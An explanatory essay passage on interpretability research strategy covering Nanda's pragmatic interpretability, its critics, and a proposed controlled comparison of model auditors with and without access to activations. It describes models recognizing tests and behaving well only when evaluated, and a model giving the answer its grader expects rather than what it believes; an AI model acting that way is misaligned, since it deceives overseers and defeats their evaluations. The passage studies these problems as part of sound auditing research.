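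In the December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on test recognition in Claude Sonnet as a case where simple steering worked better than complex methods. This case is probably the best current argument for looking inside a model, because testers cannot be sure that they have written a test the model won't recognize. Steering requires them to know roughly what one direction in the model's activations represents, but not to trace a circuit.

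### Practical tasks or complete understanding

Nanda used this example to explain why his team at Google DeepMind had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. In a July 2025 interview with podcast host Rob Wiblin, he had already discussed a more modest hope, that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be enough if people combined it with other safety methods.

The team's post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends judging research by "proxy tasks," measurable tasks that stand in for a harder goal. For example, detecting harmful requests could be a proxy for detecting a model's harmful plans. The post also recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting, reading the chain of thought, probing and steering, and developing something more complicated only if these fail.

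Critics worry that such tasks will crowd out work that takes longer to produce results. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers who have to beat simple methods will keep whatever improves the score, whether or not it helps them understand the model. A reader commenting on the Alignment Forum's copy of *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* observed that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before developing them. That is a good reason to fund some research without an immediate use, but a weaker reason to expect a particular line of research to succeed, since few unproven ideas turn out as well as Newton's.

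A better defense of complete understanding is that simple methods may stop working. A member of the DeepMind team made this point in the debate with Marks, noting that people can answer many questions about today's models from the outside but may not be able to in the future. With a nearly complete explanation of the network that adds by rotation, Nanda also found progress that the tests had missed. Nobody has a similar understanding of a language model, so comparing current tools cannot show whether it would be as useful.

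Marks argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough and approximate versions should be useful already. He expects most of the benefit to come from cases where people know what might be wrong but cannot collect examples that isolate it. For instance, a model might give the answer it believes or the answer it expects its human grader to believe. If the grader's beliefs are the only standard available, these two behaviors look identical in every test, but they might involve different features. A participant in the debate asked whether such cases would arise if developers put as much effort into collecting examples as into interpretability. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches with equal effort.

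### A comparison that could settle the question

A fair comparison would give two groups of investigators the same models, training data, time and computing budget, and let only one group see the weights and activations. Any time and computing that group used to train an SAE or another tool would count against its allowance. Both groups would look for faults that arose in ordinary training and that even the organizers did not know about. *Pando* and *AuditBench* compared investigators with and without internal tools, but tested them on behavior that researchers had planted.

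Without a list of correct answers, the organizers would have to score predictions. Each group could list situations in which it expected the model to fail, and how often, and an independent examiner would test them. False alarms would count against a group, because otherwise it could find more faults by predicting failure everywhere. A third group could have the activations but use only probes and other detectors that nobody has to interpret. If it did as well as the group with explanations, the benefit would come from access to the activations rather than from understanding the model.

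The organizers would need many models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

independent investigations. If one group finds a serious fault in 50% of models and the other in 70%, n is about 90. Anthropic's exercise had four teams and one model. AI agents could carry out the investigations at a reasonable cost, but repeating them on the same few models would not be enough, because a tool that works on one model may fail on the next.

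The examiner would also have trouble with models that recognize tests. If investigators predicted that a model would misbehave only in real use, the model might recognize the examiner's prompts as tests and behave well. The examiner would then need records of real use and would have to wait for the predicted failure.
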